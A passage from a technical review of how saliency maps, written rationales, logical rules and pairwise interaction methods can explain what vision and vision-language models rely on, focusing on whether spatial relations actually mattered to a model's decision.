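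Beyond the boxes, the paper offers two kinds of evidence, one of which is a deletion and insertion test of the maps. When the 30% of pixels ranked highest by the paper's method were removed from captioned photographs, the model's normalised confidence was 50.3, compared with 73.5 for raw attention and 52.9 for a version of LRP. The lower confidence supports the map method, but the test used the smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. It does not show that the maps stayed faithful after training had rewarded the model for changing them.

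The other evidence is that the saliency reward improved the average score on nine benchmarks by 1.5% compared with training without it. This makes it more likely that the model uses relevant evidence, though better answers do not prove that the maps explain them. One example question asks what device is to the left of an instrument that has a girl to its right. The original model wrongly said that no such device was visible. After ordinary training on written reasoning, it correctly answered "camera", and it gave the same answer after training with the saliency reward. A box around the camera would also earn the same reward whether or not the model had followed the two relations.

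Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, use no human boxes. Their system, VSTREAM, draws a map for each step of a model's written reasoning. They first define what a correct map would contain. For a step $S$, the effect of image region $R_k$ is the drop in the log-probability of the words in that step when the model cannot attend to the region:

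$$\Delta_k(S) = \log p(y_S \mid x) - \log p(y_S \mid x \text{ without } R_k)$$

If the words have a probability of 0.4 with the region and 0.1 without it, the effect is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Measuring this for every region and every step would take too long while a user is waiting, so Kang and colleagues measured it on 2,000 training examples and fitted a linear model that predicts the effects from attention weights. The model has one coefficient for each attention head in each layer, so heads whose attention is uninformative can get coefficients near zero.

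They evaluated the predictions in two ways. The first score measures how well the predicted effects rank-correlate with the measured ones. The second is the drop in log-probability after blocking the five regions with the highest scores. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | Rank correlation | Drop for top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
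| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| LRP for transformers | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

VSTREAM is about as faithful as the best slow methods by these measures, and much faster. Random scores would normally have a correlation near zero, so their correlation of 0.31 suggests that part of every method's score comes from something other than ranking the regions correctly. VSTREAM's prediction also depends on the task being familiar. When the researchers trained VSTREAM only on mathematics and tested it on documents, the correlation was 0.54.

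VSTREAM's maps look more precise than the measurements behind them. VSTREAM uses another network, DINOv3, to divide the image into regions, then spreads each region's score over its patches according to DINOv3's attention. The detail within a region therefore comes from DINOv3, not from the model that is reasoning.

Maps for individual reasoning steps can show changes that a single map would hide. The regions that mattered shifted more in unsuccessful reasoning than in successful reasoning, and a measure of this shifting predicted failure with an AUC of 0.69 after 30% of the steps. But when models wrongly reported an object, their maps often stayed fixed on one region. Mann and colleagues likewise found that a sharply focused attention map does not guarantee a correct answer.

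VSTREAM measures whether a region supports the words in a step, which tests those words more directly than overlap with a human-annotated box. It does not measure whether the final answer depended on the step. If a model writes "the green square is left of the blue square", blocking either square could make that sentence less likely, even if the answer required only that both were present. VSTREAM blocks regions in the language model, after the image encoder has mixed information between patches, so the background tokens could still contain information about the squares' order when only the two squares are blocked.

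## What can a picture express that a sentence cannot, and the reverse?

A heatmap and a written rationale could give a reader different information even if both were completely faithful to the model, because each format expresses some things easily and others with difficulty or not at all. Psychologists, linguists and logicians worked out many of these limits for diagrams and spatial language decades before saliency maps existed.

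### The same information in a less usable form

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish what a representation contains from how easily someone can use it. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other.

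A 14 × 14 saliency map is informationally equivalent to 196 sentences that each give the score of one patch. A reader checking whether the patch below the hottest one is also hot will find the two patches touching on the map, but their scores 14 sentences apart in a list written row by row. Larkin and Simon define a diagram as a representation that indexes information by its location in a plane, whereas a sentential representation puts its elements in a single sequence. Indexing by location reduces search because it stores facts about one place together.

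A diagram also helps with recognition. People easily notice a smooth curve or a maximum in points on a graph, but not in a table of the same coordinates. Larkin and Simon expect diagrams and sentences to differ less in the final step, when the reader draws a conclusion from facts already found and recognised.

These advantages depend on the reader's knowledge. A chess expert can see an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. A radiologist and a programmer may also recognise different things in a heatmap of a chest scan.

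Real heatmaps and written rationales rarely contain the same information. For example, the phrase "water in the lower half of the image" doesn't give enough detail to redraw a heatmap. We therefore also need to know what each format can express at all.

### What a reader gets for free

Shimojima, in *Sketching Formal Semantics of Graphical Meaning Derivation*, describes a diagram that lists five runners in a row, such as Gil, Jon, Bob, Ken, Ron. Its only convention is that the runner whose name is *n*th from the left finished *n*th. But a reader can also see that Ken finished after Jon, because Ken's name is further right, and that two people finished between Jon and Ron. With five sentences such as "Jon finished second", the reader would have to compare the numbers.

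Someone who draws the known facts can then read consequences off the drawing without deriving them separately, which Shimojima (2002) calls a free ride in *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off*. Stenning and Oberlander (1992) caution in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams* that this still involves inference, much of which takes place while people construct the drawing, search it and read off the conclusion.

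The extra meanings depend on the basic convention. If the diagram counted places from the right, Ken being to the right of Jon would mean that Ken finished earlier. They also depend on "right of" on the page following the same rules as "later than" in the race. For example, if Ken is right of Bob and Bob is right of Jon, then Ken is right of Jon, and the same holds for "later than".

This account helps explain why heatmaps can mislead people about relations. In a basic saliency map, the brightness of each place shows that place's score. Viewers can also read the order of two bright patches in the image directly from the map, without having to infer it (a "free ride"), but the map's convention doesn't link that order to the model's decision rule.

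### What a drawing has to settle

We can write "there is a cup beside a plate" without deciding which side the cup is on, but if we draw the scene, we have to choose. Stenning and Oberlander use the term "specificity" for the way graphical systems force people to include certain kinds of information, especially about spatial relations. Bishop Berkeley had already noticed that a drawn triangle has to be equilateral, isosceles or irregular, while the word "triangle" covers all three.

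In the strictest systems, each diagram fits exactly one possible situation. Shimojima's example is a table with printers as rows and functions as columns, where a circle means the printer has the function and a blank means it doesn't. Such a table cannot express only that exactly two printers have function 1, because whoever draws it also has to show which two and fill in every other column. With three printers and six functions, the statement is consistent with $3 \times 2^{15} = 98{,}304$ different tables.

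The same property makes the table useful. If the column for function 2 is blank, a reader sees at once that none of the printers has it, even though nobody entered that as a separate fact. In *A cognitive theory of graphical and linguistic reasoning*, Stenning and Oberlander (1997) propose that graphical representations "limit abstraction and thereby aid processibility".

A saliency map is specific about position. Suppose a classifier accepts any image with a green square somewhere in the left half. If the square is in column 2, the map will highlight column 2, but it won't show that the classifier would also accept a square in column 5. The sentence "there is a green square in the left half" describes the rule better because it doesn't specify a column.

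### What spatial words keep

Landau and Jackendoff (1993), in *"What" and "where" in spatial language and spatial cognition*, argue that nouns for objects preserve detailed shape, including axes, surfaces and parts, while statements of location use only very coarse geometry, mainly the objects' main axes. Prepositions express relations such as containment, contact and relative direction, usually without measurements. In "the teapot is left of the vase", "teapot" implies a handle and a spout, but "left of" could equally describe two bricks, whether they were one centimetre or one metre apart.

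In *The Fundamental System of Spatial Schemas in Language*, Talmy identifies which features of a scene a preposition preserves by changing the scene until the word no longer applies. We can still say "the board lay across the road" if we change the board's colour or thickness, but not if we turn it to lie along the road.

Some spatial words also involve forces, and *Geometry and Force Dynamics in Simple Spatial Terms* separates these from geometric terms such as "above" and "left". "The cup is on the shelf" normally implies that the shelf supports the cup, whereas a picture shows only that they touch.

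We can measure the loss of position in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. If a target is equally likely to be in any cell of a 14 × 14 grid, its position is worth

$$\log_2 196 \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

A description that leaves $n$ cells possible removes $\log_2(196/n)$ of them:

| Description | Cells still possible | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|
| "In the left half" | 98 | 1.0 |
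| "In the top left quarter" | 49 | 2.0 |
| "Left of the car", with the car known to be in column 3 | 28 | 2.8 |
| A map with a blob of 3 × 3 bright cells | 9 | 4.4 |
| A map with one marked cell | 1 | 7.6 |

The calculation slightly overstates the map's advantage, because in real photographs the central cells are more likely from the start. A sentence can match the map by giving coordinates, such as "row 5, column 9", but people rarely write that way, and readers would have to find the cell themselves.

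A picture can give more information about position without giving more about the decision. Suppose we think a classifier is equally likely to follow rule F, which requires the green square to be left of the blue one, or rule G, which requires only that both are present. Learning which rule it follows would give us 1 bit of information. An occlusion map can show exactly where both squares are without reducing our uncertainty about the rule, because ideal versions of F and G produce the same map. The sentence "the green square had to be left of the blue one" supplies that bit if it is faithful.

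### Whose left?

"Left of the car" can mean the viewer's left or the car's own left. Linguists call the chosen point of view a frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the same ball is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to its left from the viewpoint of a woman in the scene, and to its right from the car's own viewpoint. English speakers usually prefer the camera's frame if nobody specifies one.

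An unclear frame of reference can remove most of the information in a phrase such as "left of the car". If a car in columns 7 and 8 of the grid is facing the camera, the viewer's left covers columns 1–6 and the car's left covers columns 9–14. When we know which frame applies, the phrase leaves 84 possible cells and removes 1.2 bits of uncertainty. When both frames are equally likely, it leaves 168 cells and removes only 0.2 bits.

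To interpret a vision-language model's spatial wording, we therefore need to know which frame it uses. Lee and colleagues developed a test called COMFORT, which uses computer-generated images of an object at 10-degree steps around a reference object. The model has to answer questions such as "Is the ball to the left of the car?" If $\theta$ is the angle between the ball's actual direction and the exact direction named in the question, an ideal model's probability of answering yes would be

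$$\lambda(\theta) = \frac{\cos\theta + 1}{2}$$

The curve is 1 in the exact direction, 0.5 at right angles to it and 0 in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues calculated the average error from this curve for each frame. The frame with the lowest error best fits the model's answers.

Six of the nine models clearly defaulted to the viewer's frame when the question didn't specify one. GPT-4o's error was 35.1 for the viewer's frame, 50.9 for the object's frame and 51.3 for the frame of a person in the scene, compared with about 46 for random answers. The three models with no clear default also often reported objects that weren't there.

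Instructions to use another frame of reference hardly helped. On images of objects with a front, such as cars and chairs, GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time when told to use the camera's viewpoint. Its average over all three frames was 60.3%, which implies an average of about 51% for the other two, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Anything within 90 degrees of the named direction counted as correct, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people draw the boundaries differently.

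GPT-4o was tested in 109 languages with machine-translated questions. Languages differ in how they apply the viewer's directions to an object without a front, such as a ball. English speakers reverse front and back but keep left and right. Tamil speakers reverse both pairs, and Hausa speakers reverse neither. GPT-4o's answers fitted the English convention best in all three languages, so "in front of" in a Hausa rationale could mislead a Hausa speaker.

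COMFORT tested models from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found similar problems. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) describes a robotics model, RoboBrain2.5, that tends to use the camera's frame, although people asking for a space "to the right of the chair" often mean the chair's right. The team first tried explaining in the prompt how to convert between the two frames, then added a separate step in which the model determines which way the object faces. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) reports that existing models often answer inconsistently because their training includes too little about frames and the directions objects face. If the frame can change from one answer to the next, a reader cannot assume that "left" means the left of the image.

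*Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) tested whether such answers depend on the image. When the experimenters removed the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell by 14.80% on questions in the camera's frame of reference, but rose by 1.12% on questions in other frames. The model apparently got little useful information from the image for those questions. If it explained that a bag was "on the man's right", a reader might wrongly assume that the answer was based on which way he was facing.

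Newer models also have difficulty changing viewpoint. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapted a clinical memory test in which people study a picture of a landscape and then identify the same place among four pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna was right in all 20 trials where the viewpoint stayed the same, but in only 31% of 80 trials where it changed. With a changed viewpoint, chance was 25% and a human observer scored 82%. When Frey replaced the wrong options with landscapes whose layouts differed more, GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose to 55%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 39% to 85%. These two models therefore have some information about layout, but it is coarse. The result is only indirect evidence about rationales, because distinguishing similar landscapes is harder than working out which side of a car is its left, and Frey did not test spatial wording.

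An unqualified "left" in a model's rationale most likely refers to the left of the image. Phrases such as "on the driver's left" need more checking, since models perform worst when directions depend on a viewpoint other than the camera's. Heatmaps avoid this ambiguity because their left is always the left of the image.

### What one heatmap leaves out

Some simple sentences, such as "No weapon is present", have no direct equivalent in a single heatmap. Negation is one of the gaps that Rabold and colleagues identified. In Shimojima's printer table, a blank cell expresses absence because the column heading specifies what is missing. A dark patch on a saliency map has no such heading, so it could mean either that nothing relevant was there or that the model ignored something relevant.

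The sentence "Either of two windows is enough" covers several possible situations, but a heatmap describes one image. Shimojima cites Barwise and Etchemendy's observation that pictures are good at expressing "and" but not "or". If a heatmap highlights both windows, readers could just as easily conclude that the model needed both. Occlusion leaves both windows dark, as it does with any redundant evidence, because when one window is covered the model can still use the other.

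The sentence "The window is always above the door" makes a claim about many images that an average of their heatmaps doesn't express. Suppose there are two images, each a column of three cells, and the model uses both the window and the door, so each object's cell scores 1 and the empty cell scores 0. The window is at the top and the door in the middle in one image, and the window is in the middle and the door at the bottom in the other. The average map is 0.5, 1, 0.5 from top to bottom, and it would be the same if the door were above the window in both images.

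The table compares the formats, assuming each explanation is faithful. "Shown" means the format can express the information in its usual form, and "added" means it needs an extra convention, such as a label, arrow, coordinate or another panel. "Relation" means the arrangement mattered to the model, not just that it is visible in the image.

| Format | Position | Extent | Feature value | Relation | Absence | Alternatives | Generality |
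|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency or attention map | Shown | Shown | Added | Added | Added | Added | Not shown |
| Activation map | Shown | Shown | Added | Added | Added | Added | Not shown |
| Optimised image | Not shown | Not shown | Shown | Not shown | Not shown | Added | Added |
| Set of example images | Added | Added | Shown | Added | Added | Shown | Added |
| Feature label | Not shown | Not shown | Shown | Added | Added | Added | Shown |
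| Written rationale | Shown, coarsely | Added | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Logical rule | Added | Added | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |

Some of these entries are matters of judgement. A feature label could include a relation, but most labelling methods use vocabularies that have no words for relations. A written rationale can express generality with "always", though people normally use rationales to explain one decision. The last two rows also assume that the vocabulary includes the right words.

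### Labels, arrows and extra panels

These are arguably limits of bare heatmaps, not of pictures in general. Designers can add a crossed-out weapon to show that no weapon is present, or an arrow to show "left of". They can also use small multiples, a row of similar pictures that differ in one respect. Rabold and colleagues, for example, mark three windows in a photograph of a house as A, B and C, and state beside the photograph that the windows are left of each other.

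Stenning and Oberlander accept much of this objection and say that nearly all real graphical systems use conventions to recover some abstraction. For example, logic teachers can represent "all A are B" by drawing circle A inside circle B and shading A. The shading means that something must be in that region, while the unshaded part of B may be empty. One drawing then covers both the case where some B are not A and the case where A and B are the same. But such conventions recover only some abstractions, and a system may have no single drawing for an arbitrary set of possibilities.

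With small multiples, the number of panels can grow quickly. To show that either of two windows is enough, we could draw four panels showing both windows, only the left, only the right, and neither, labeled yes, yes, yes and no. Three windows would need eight panels and ten would need 1,024, while the sentence "any one window is enough" stays the same length. A legend could replace most of the panels, but then its words would express the rule.

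Readers also have to learn each convention. An arrow between two squares might mean "left of", "moves towards" or "causes", and an arrow for "left of" still needs a frame of reference. In Larkin and Simon's terms, a diagram is useful only to people who know how to make the relevant inferences from it.

The objection is still right that explanations can combine formats. A map can give the position while a sentence gives the relation, and numbered regions can connect the two. But an arrow labelled "left of" is no more faithful than the same words in a rationale. Two panels showing the squares in opposite orders, each with the model's output, provide evidence as well as a description, because they would distinguish F from G.

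## How can an explanation show that a relation mattered?

One way to look for evidence that a model used a relation is to score pairs of parts as well as single parts. Let $v$ be the model's output when only the named squares are visible. The interaction score of a green and a blue square is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{blue}) + v(\text{neither})$$

The interaction score measures what the two squares contribute together beyond what they contribute separately. It is the classifier's output with both squares, minus its output with each square alone, plus its output with neither. A classifier that needs both squares gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. One that accepts either square gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and one that adds half a point for each gives 0. The interaction score therefore distinguishes these three classifiers, although their Shapley values are the same.

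Masking doesn't distinguish F, which requires the green square to be left of the blue one, from G, which requires only that both be present, because it never moves the squares.

### Moving parts instead of removing them

The swap test exchanges two parts and keeps both in the image. It separates F from G because only F's output changes.

A swap also changes where each square is in the image, so a fall in the output might have nothing to do with the relation. Consider a third classifier, H, which outputs yes if both squares are present and the green one is in the left half. In a row of eight cells with green in column 3 and blue in column 5, the outputs are:

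| Classifier | Original | One square masked | Squares swapped | Both moved three columns right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: green left of blue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G: both present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H: both present, green in the left half | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swap shows that F and H depend on position. Shifting both squares by the same amount then distinguishes F from H, because it changes both positions but preserves the relation. However, a classifier that required green to be exactly two columns left of blue would give the same outputs as F in both tests, so we would also have to vary the distance between the squares.

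### From swaps to a rule

Rabold, Deininger and colleagues turned swaps into an explanation method, LIME-Aleph. Aleph is a program for inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive examples, negative examples and known facts. LIME-Aleph explains one decision in five steps:

1. LIME scores the cells of a regular grid, and the method keeps the $k$ cells with the highest scores.
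2. The method records each cell's colour and the relations between the cells. The available relations are left of, right of, top of and bottom of, plus "on" and "under" for cells that touch vertically.
3. For each relation, it exchanges the two cells in the original image and recalculates the relations.
4. The classifier processes each altered image. If its probability for the class reaches a threshold, the image becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one. The original image is the first positive example.
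5. Aleph starts from a detailed description of one positive example and drops conditions, looking for a rule that covers as many positive examples as possible and avoids the negative ones.

Rabold and colleagues tried this on the network they had trained to follow F's rule, with $k = 3$ and a threshold of 0.8. For one image, the method produced three positive and four negative examples, and Aleph found the rule that a green square is left of a blue square. The rule was correct for all seven examples. For a second image, Aleph found a differently worded rule with the same meaning.

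The seven examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they include at most three new images. Three cells form only three pairs, and each new image comes from exchanging one pair. The same pair can satisfy several relations, such as green left of blue and blue right of green, and each relation adds an example.

In the second experiment, a tower needed a blue block at the bottom, with a green and a cyan block stacked directly on it in either order. The network classified 98.70% of validation images correctly. With $k = 3$, Aleph learned only that the cyan block must be on another block, a rule that fitted 9 of the 11 examples (81.82%). These numbers match a tower with green on top, cyan in the middle and blue at the bottom. If green and blue swap places, cyan is still on another block, so the rule accepts an image that the network rejects.

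Adding a fourth cell, from the background, produced the rule that cyan is above blue. This rule also holds for every tower, but it leaves out the green block and doesn't require the blocks to touch. Rabold and colleagues describe both rules as too general. The small number of rearrangements may be part of the problem. Three blocks can be stacked in six orders, and a single swap of two blocks can produce only three of the other five.

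LIME-Aleph can fail in the opposite way from masking. If it were applied to G with the two squares and one background cell, every swap would leave both squares in the image, so every example would be positive. Without a negative example, the rule would not have to include either square. An explanation of F therefore needs both masking, which can show that the two squares are necessary, and swapping, which can show that their order matters.

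The list of relations and attributes also limits what the rule can express. The experiments recorded only colour and relations, not absolute position, so "green left of blue" could fit all the examples generated from H. Rabold and colleagues suggest that a cell's general location could be another attribute, which would make it possible to express H's real rule. They also acknowledge that they used artificial images with interchangeable squares. Objects in photographs are harder to swap because their outlines are irregular. They propose finding small important regions with a method such as LRP, then placing a standard shape, such as a circle, over each one so that the contents can be swapped.

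### Rules learned from unaltered photographs

CoReX, which Finzel, Hilme and colleagues introduced for convolutional networks, avoids this difficulty by leaving the objects in place. It searches for relations that distinguish the images a network assigns to one class from those it assigns to another.

To find the parts, CoReX uses concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP. Ordinary LRP passes the whole class score back to the pixels. CRP passes back only the share that went through one chosen filter $c$:

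$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

The factor $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to the chosen filter and 0 otherwise. If a teapot's score is 4 and a filter that responds to handles receives 1.5 of it, the map distributes only that 1.5. To name the filter, a person looks at the images in which it contributed most to the class. CRP treats each filter as a single concept, although some filters respond to several unrelated things.

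CoReX keeps the most relevant filters in the last convolutional layer, outlines the image region where each one is relevant, and calculates relations between the outlines. It determines "left of" by comparing the outlines' centres, and other relations describe overlap, distance and compass direction. Aleph then learns rules from these facts, using the network's own decisions as labels. In Finzel and colleagues' running example, a rule classifies an image as a teapot if it has a spout and a handle, both with positive relevance, and the spout is right of the handle.

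The table reports two kinds of test. Fidelity is the share of images that the rules and the network assign to the same class. In the ablation test, the researchers first switched off filters with low relevance, then also switched off the filters that appear in the rules. If the network needs the filters in the rules, its F1 score should fall at the second step.

| Images and target class | Filters in the rules | Fidelity | F1, low-relevance filters off | F1, rule filters also off |
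|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with correctly placed features, training | 44 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Faces with correctly placed features, test | 31 | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women (against men), training | 10 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Women (against men), test | 10 | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Men (against women), training | 9 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Men (against women), test | 6 | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.867 |
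| Teapots (against vases), training | 10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Vases (against teapots), training | 13 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tumour tissue (against healthy), training | 6 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Tumour tissue (against healthy), test | 7 | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The fidelity figures are less impressive than they look. Finzel and colleagues learned separate rules from the training and test images, and each figure appears to have been calculated on the same images Aleph learned from. Aleph also stores any positive example it can't generalise from as a separate entry, which could raise agreement without explaining anything.

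Even perfect agreement on new images would not show that the network used the relation. Suppose that green is on the left in every available image with both squares. The rule "green left of blue" then agrees with G every time. Similarly, in the CoReX experiments, one rule for the photographs of men and women involved an artefact at the image border. When the researchers excluded it, Aleph found other concepts and relations that agreed with the network just as well, except on one unusual image. The network had not changed, so agreement could not determine which set of rules described how it worked.

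Another rule for recognising women was that the eyes are above a smiling mouth. Eyes are above the mouth in almost any upright portrait, so this relation can hardly help to separate women from men, though the smile might. In rules like this one, "above" may only require that both features are present.

The ablation results vary a lot between datasets. They don't support the teapot rule, since the network still classified every image correctly with all ten filters in the rules switched off. It may have relied on other features, or on redundant ones. The effect was largest for faces, where F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.299 on the training images. That test switched off 44 additional filters, so a useful comparison would be to switch off 44 other relevant filters instead.

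Finzel and colleagues conclude that the spatial arrangement in the learned rules also contributes to the classifier's performance. The ablation can't establish this, because switching off a filter removes a concept everywhere without moving it. The design of the face images provides better evidence, since both classes have eyes, a nose and a mouth, but in one class these features are in the wrong places. A network that separates the classes almost perfectly must be sensitive to where the features are, though it might check each position separately, as H does, instead of comparing them.

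### Links between two images

Several methods draw lines between parts, and what a line means depends on the model's output. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, explain why a model considers two images similar. The model turns images $x$ and $x'$ into vectors $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$, and the similarity is their dot product. Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each of the $h$ numbers in the vector, once for each image, and multiplies the resulting maps:

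$$R_{ii'} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x)_i\; \text{LRP}(\phi_m, x')_{i'}$$

A strong link between pixel $i$ in one image and pixel $i'$ in the other means both contributed to the same components of the vectors. In networks without constant terms, the links add up to the similarity score.

The number of possible links between two images is the square of the number of pixels per image, so two 128 × 128 images have about 268 million. The product formula needs only $2h$ ordinary LRP maps, which avoids passing all these pairs through the network. Eberle and colleagues also reduced $h$ to 100 with a random projection and grouped the pixels into 8 × 8 blocks, which leaves 65,536 links.

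One test of BiLRP used a task with a known answer, in which a small network learned to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. BiLRP recovered the matches better than three simpler methods. On photographs, its links showed some odd reasons for the similarity scores. In one pair, BiLRP linked a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head. In another, the network rated two frames of a golfer's swing as similar partly because of a small red object in the grass.

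These links show correspondence between two images, not a relation within one image. Suppose a model represents an image by two numbers, the amounts of green and blue. If we compare an image of the two squares with a copy in which they are swapped, BiLRP links green to green and blue to blue. The lines cross because the order changed, but the order did not affect the similarity, which is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, the same as for two identical images. Similarly, Eberle and colleagues compared historical astronomical illustrations that differed by a rotation and found that their high similarity came mainly from fixed elements at the centre and border, not from matching the parts that had rotated.

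A link can express a relation if the model's features are relational. To compare scanned tables of numbers, Eberle and colleagues built a network that detects pairs of neighbouring digits. If $a_j$ is the map of places where digit $j$ occurs, the feature for "$j$ followed by $k$" is

$$a_{jk} = \min\{a_j,\ \tau(a_k)\}$$

where $\tau$ shifts the second map sideways by 8, 10 or 12 pixels, and the network takes the highest result. The feature is active only if both digits are present at the right distance and in the right order, so 37 and 73 activate different features. BiLRP's links between matching pairs then do reflect order, but we know this from the design of the network, not from the lines.

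### Links between words and regions

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, so an explanation can link words to patches. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the same four-term difference as the interaction score, with the whole image and the whole caption as the two parts:

$$f(a, b) - f(r_a, b) - f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)$$

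Here $a$ is the image, $b$ the caption, $r_a$ a black image and $r_b$ a caption containing only padding. The method divides this quantity among pairs of features by applying the idea behind Integrated Gradients to both inputs, then adds up the shares for each word-patch pair. Selecting a word gives a heatmap of the patches that raised or lowered the score in combination with that word.

In OpenAI's original CLIP, the image patch most strongly linked to an object's name fell inside that object's bounding box in 79.0% of cases on the COCO collection of everyday photographs. The best simpler method reached 54.6%. When a caption named two objects in the image, the links between one object's name and the other object were negative 65.6% of the time, so a mismatch often lowers CLIP's score for the caption.

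Moeller and colleagues also replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one. In a hand-checked set of 100 image-caption pairs, the score fell in 95.2% of cases. This tests whether CLIP's score responds to a wrong object. To test a relation, we could swap the objects' names in the caption, turning "a green square left of a blue square" into "a blue square left of a green square". If the score stays the same, a bright link between "left of" and the squares is not evidence that the relation mattered. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that CLIP often fails this kind of test.

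### How many pairs can a method afford?

Links between words and patches leave out pairs of patches in the same image, such as the green and blue squares. FIxLIP, which Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced, covers all pairs. It masks random sets of patches and words, records CLIP's score for each set $M$ of visible parts, and fits the approximation

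$$\hat{v}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The link $e_{ij}$ is the extra amount that parts $i$ and $j$ contribute when both are visible. FIxLIP can use either Shapley interactions or Banzhaf interactions, and in the Banzhaf version each part is visible independently with probability $p$. A higher $p$ masks less of the image, which keeps it closer to the images the model normally receives. For two squares, the fit is exact at any $p$, and both F and G get a link of 1 between the squares and zero for everything else.

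An input with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 226 parts, which form $226 \times 225 / 2 = 25{,}425$ pairs. Doubling the number of parts would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. To reduce the work, Baniecki and colleagues can restrict the calculation to the 72 parts with the highest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or to the 5,880 pairs of a text token and a patch. The second option leaves out pairs of two patches, which are the pairs that could link two objects in the image.

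The method also saves time because CLIP processes images and text separately. If we encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions, we can combine them into a million image-caption scores with little extra computation. This made the model's part of the calculation over 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same approach to a medical image-text model. Extending the approach to groups of three would take much more computation, since 226 parts form 1,898,400 triples.

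The pairs are useful for matching objects to words. In one test, Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs into one image and measured how much of the explanation connected each word to the right photograph, where chance is 0.25. Ordinary Shapley values scored 0.37, FIxLIP with $p = 0.7$ scored 0.85, and the method of Moeller and colleagues scored 0.92. But FIxLIP did better on insertion and deletion, probably because it also includes single parts and pairs within the image. One of its explanations linked the word "doll" to a patch showing the word "dollar", a mistake that could easily be missed in a heatmap for the whole caption.

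Pairs of patch tokens inside a model are harder to interpret than pairs of masked image regions. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) replaced one object's tokens in an encoded image of two objects with the average of the other's. The model identified the spatial relation without a significant loss of accuracy, so one object's tokens were enough. If either object's tokens allow a correct answer and removing both does not, the interaction score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A classifier that accepts either square gets the same score, even though the answer here depends on a relation between the two objects.

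### Graphs of sufficient regions

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes structured attention graphs, which connect different sets of patches from one image. The graph begins with the smallest sets that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. Each line leads from a set to the same set with one patch removed, and the graph shows the new confidence. A large drop means the patch was important in combination with the others in that set.

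These graphs can express "and" and "or". Each of two windows starts its own branch if either is enough for the classifier, and the pair starts a single branch if the classifier needs both. F and G have the same graph, which starts with both squares at confidence 1 and leads to each square alone at confidence 0.

The number of possible sets of patches grows much faster than the number of pairs, and a 7 × 7 grid has about 8.2 billion sets of ten. Shitole and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps only the best 3 or 15 sets at each step and tries adding promising patches to them. Beam search found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer for about 80% of ImageNet validation images, compared with about 50% for Grad-CAM.

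It is less clear how often an image has several separate explanations. One of their tables gives an average of 1.87 sufficient regions with no overlap, but another reports one region for 79% of images and two for 15%, which implies an average closer to 1.2. The graph seems to help when there are several. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that people using it predicted the effect of covering parts of such images with 86% accuracy, compared with 57% without an explanation.

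### Rearranging natural images

Objects in a photograph are hard to swap cleanly. They may differ in size, cast shadows or partly hide something else, and cutting them out leaves gaps that an editor has to fill. A drop in the model's confidence could come from any of these changes.

One control is to make a similar edit that preserves the relation, such as cutting out both objects and pasting them back a short distance away in the same arrangement. If confidence is 0.9 for the original photograph, 0.8 after this control and 0.3 after the swap, the best estimate of the swap's own effect is 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3), not 0.6. Mirroring the whole photograph reverses left and right without leaving seams, but it also reverses lettering and moves everything else.

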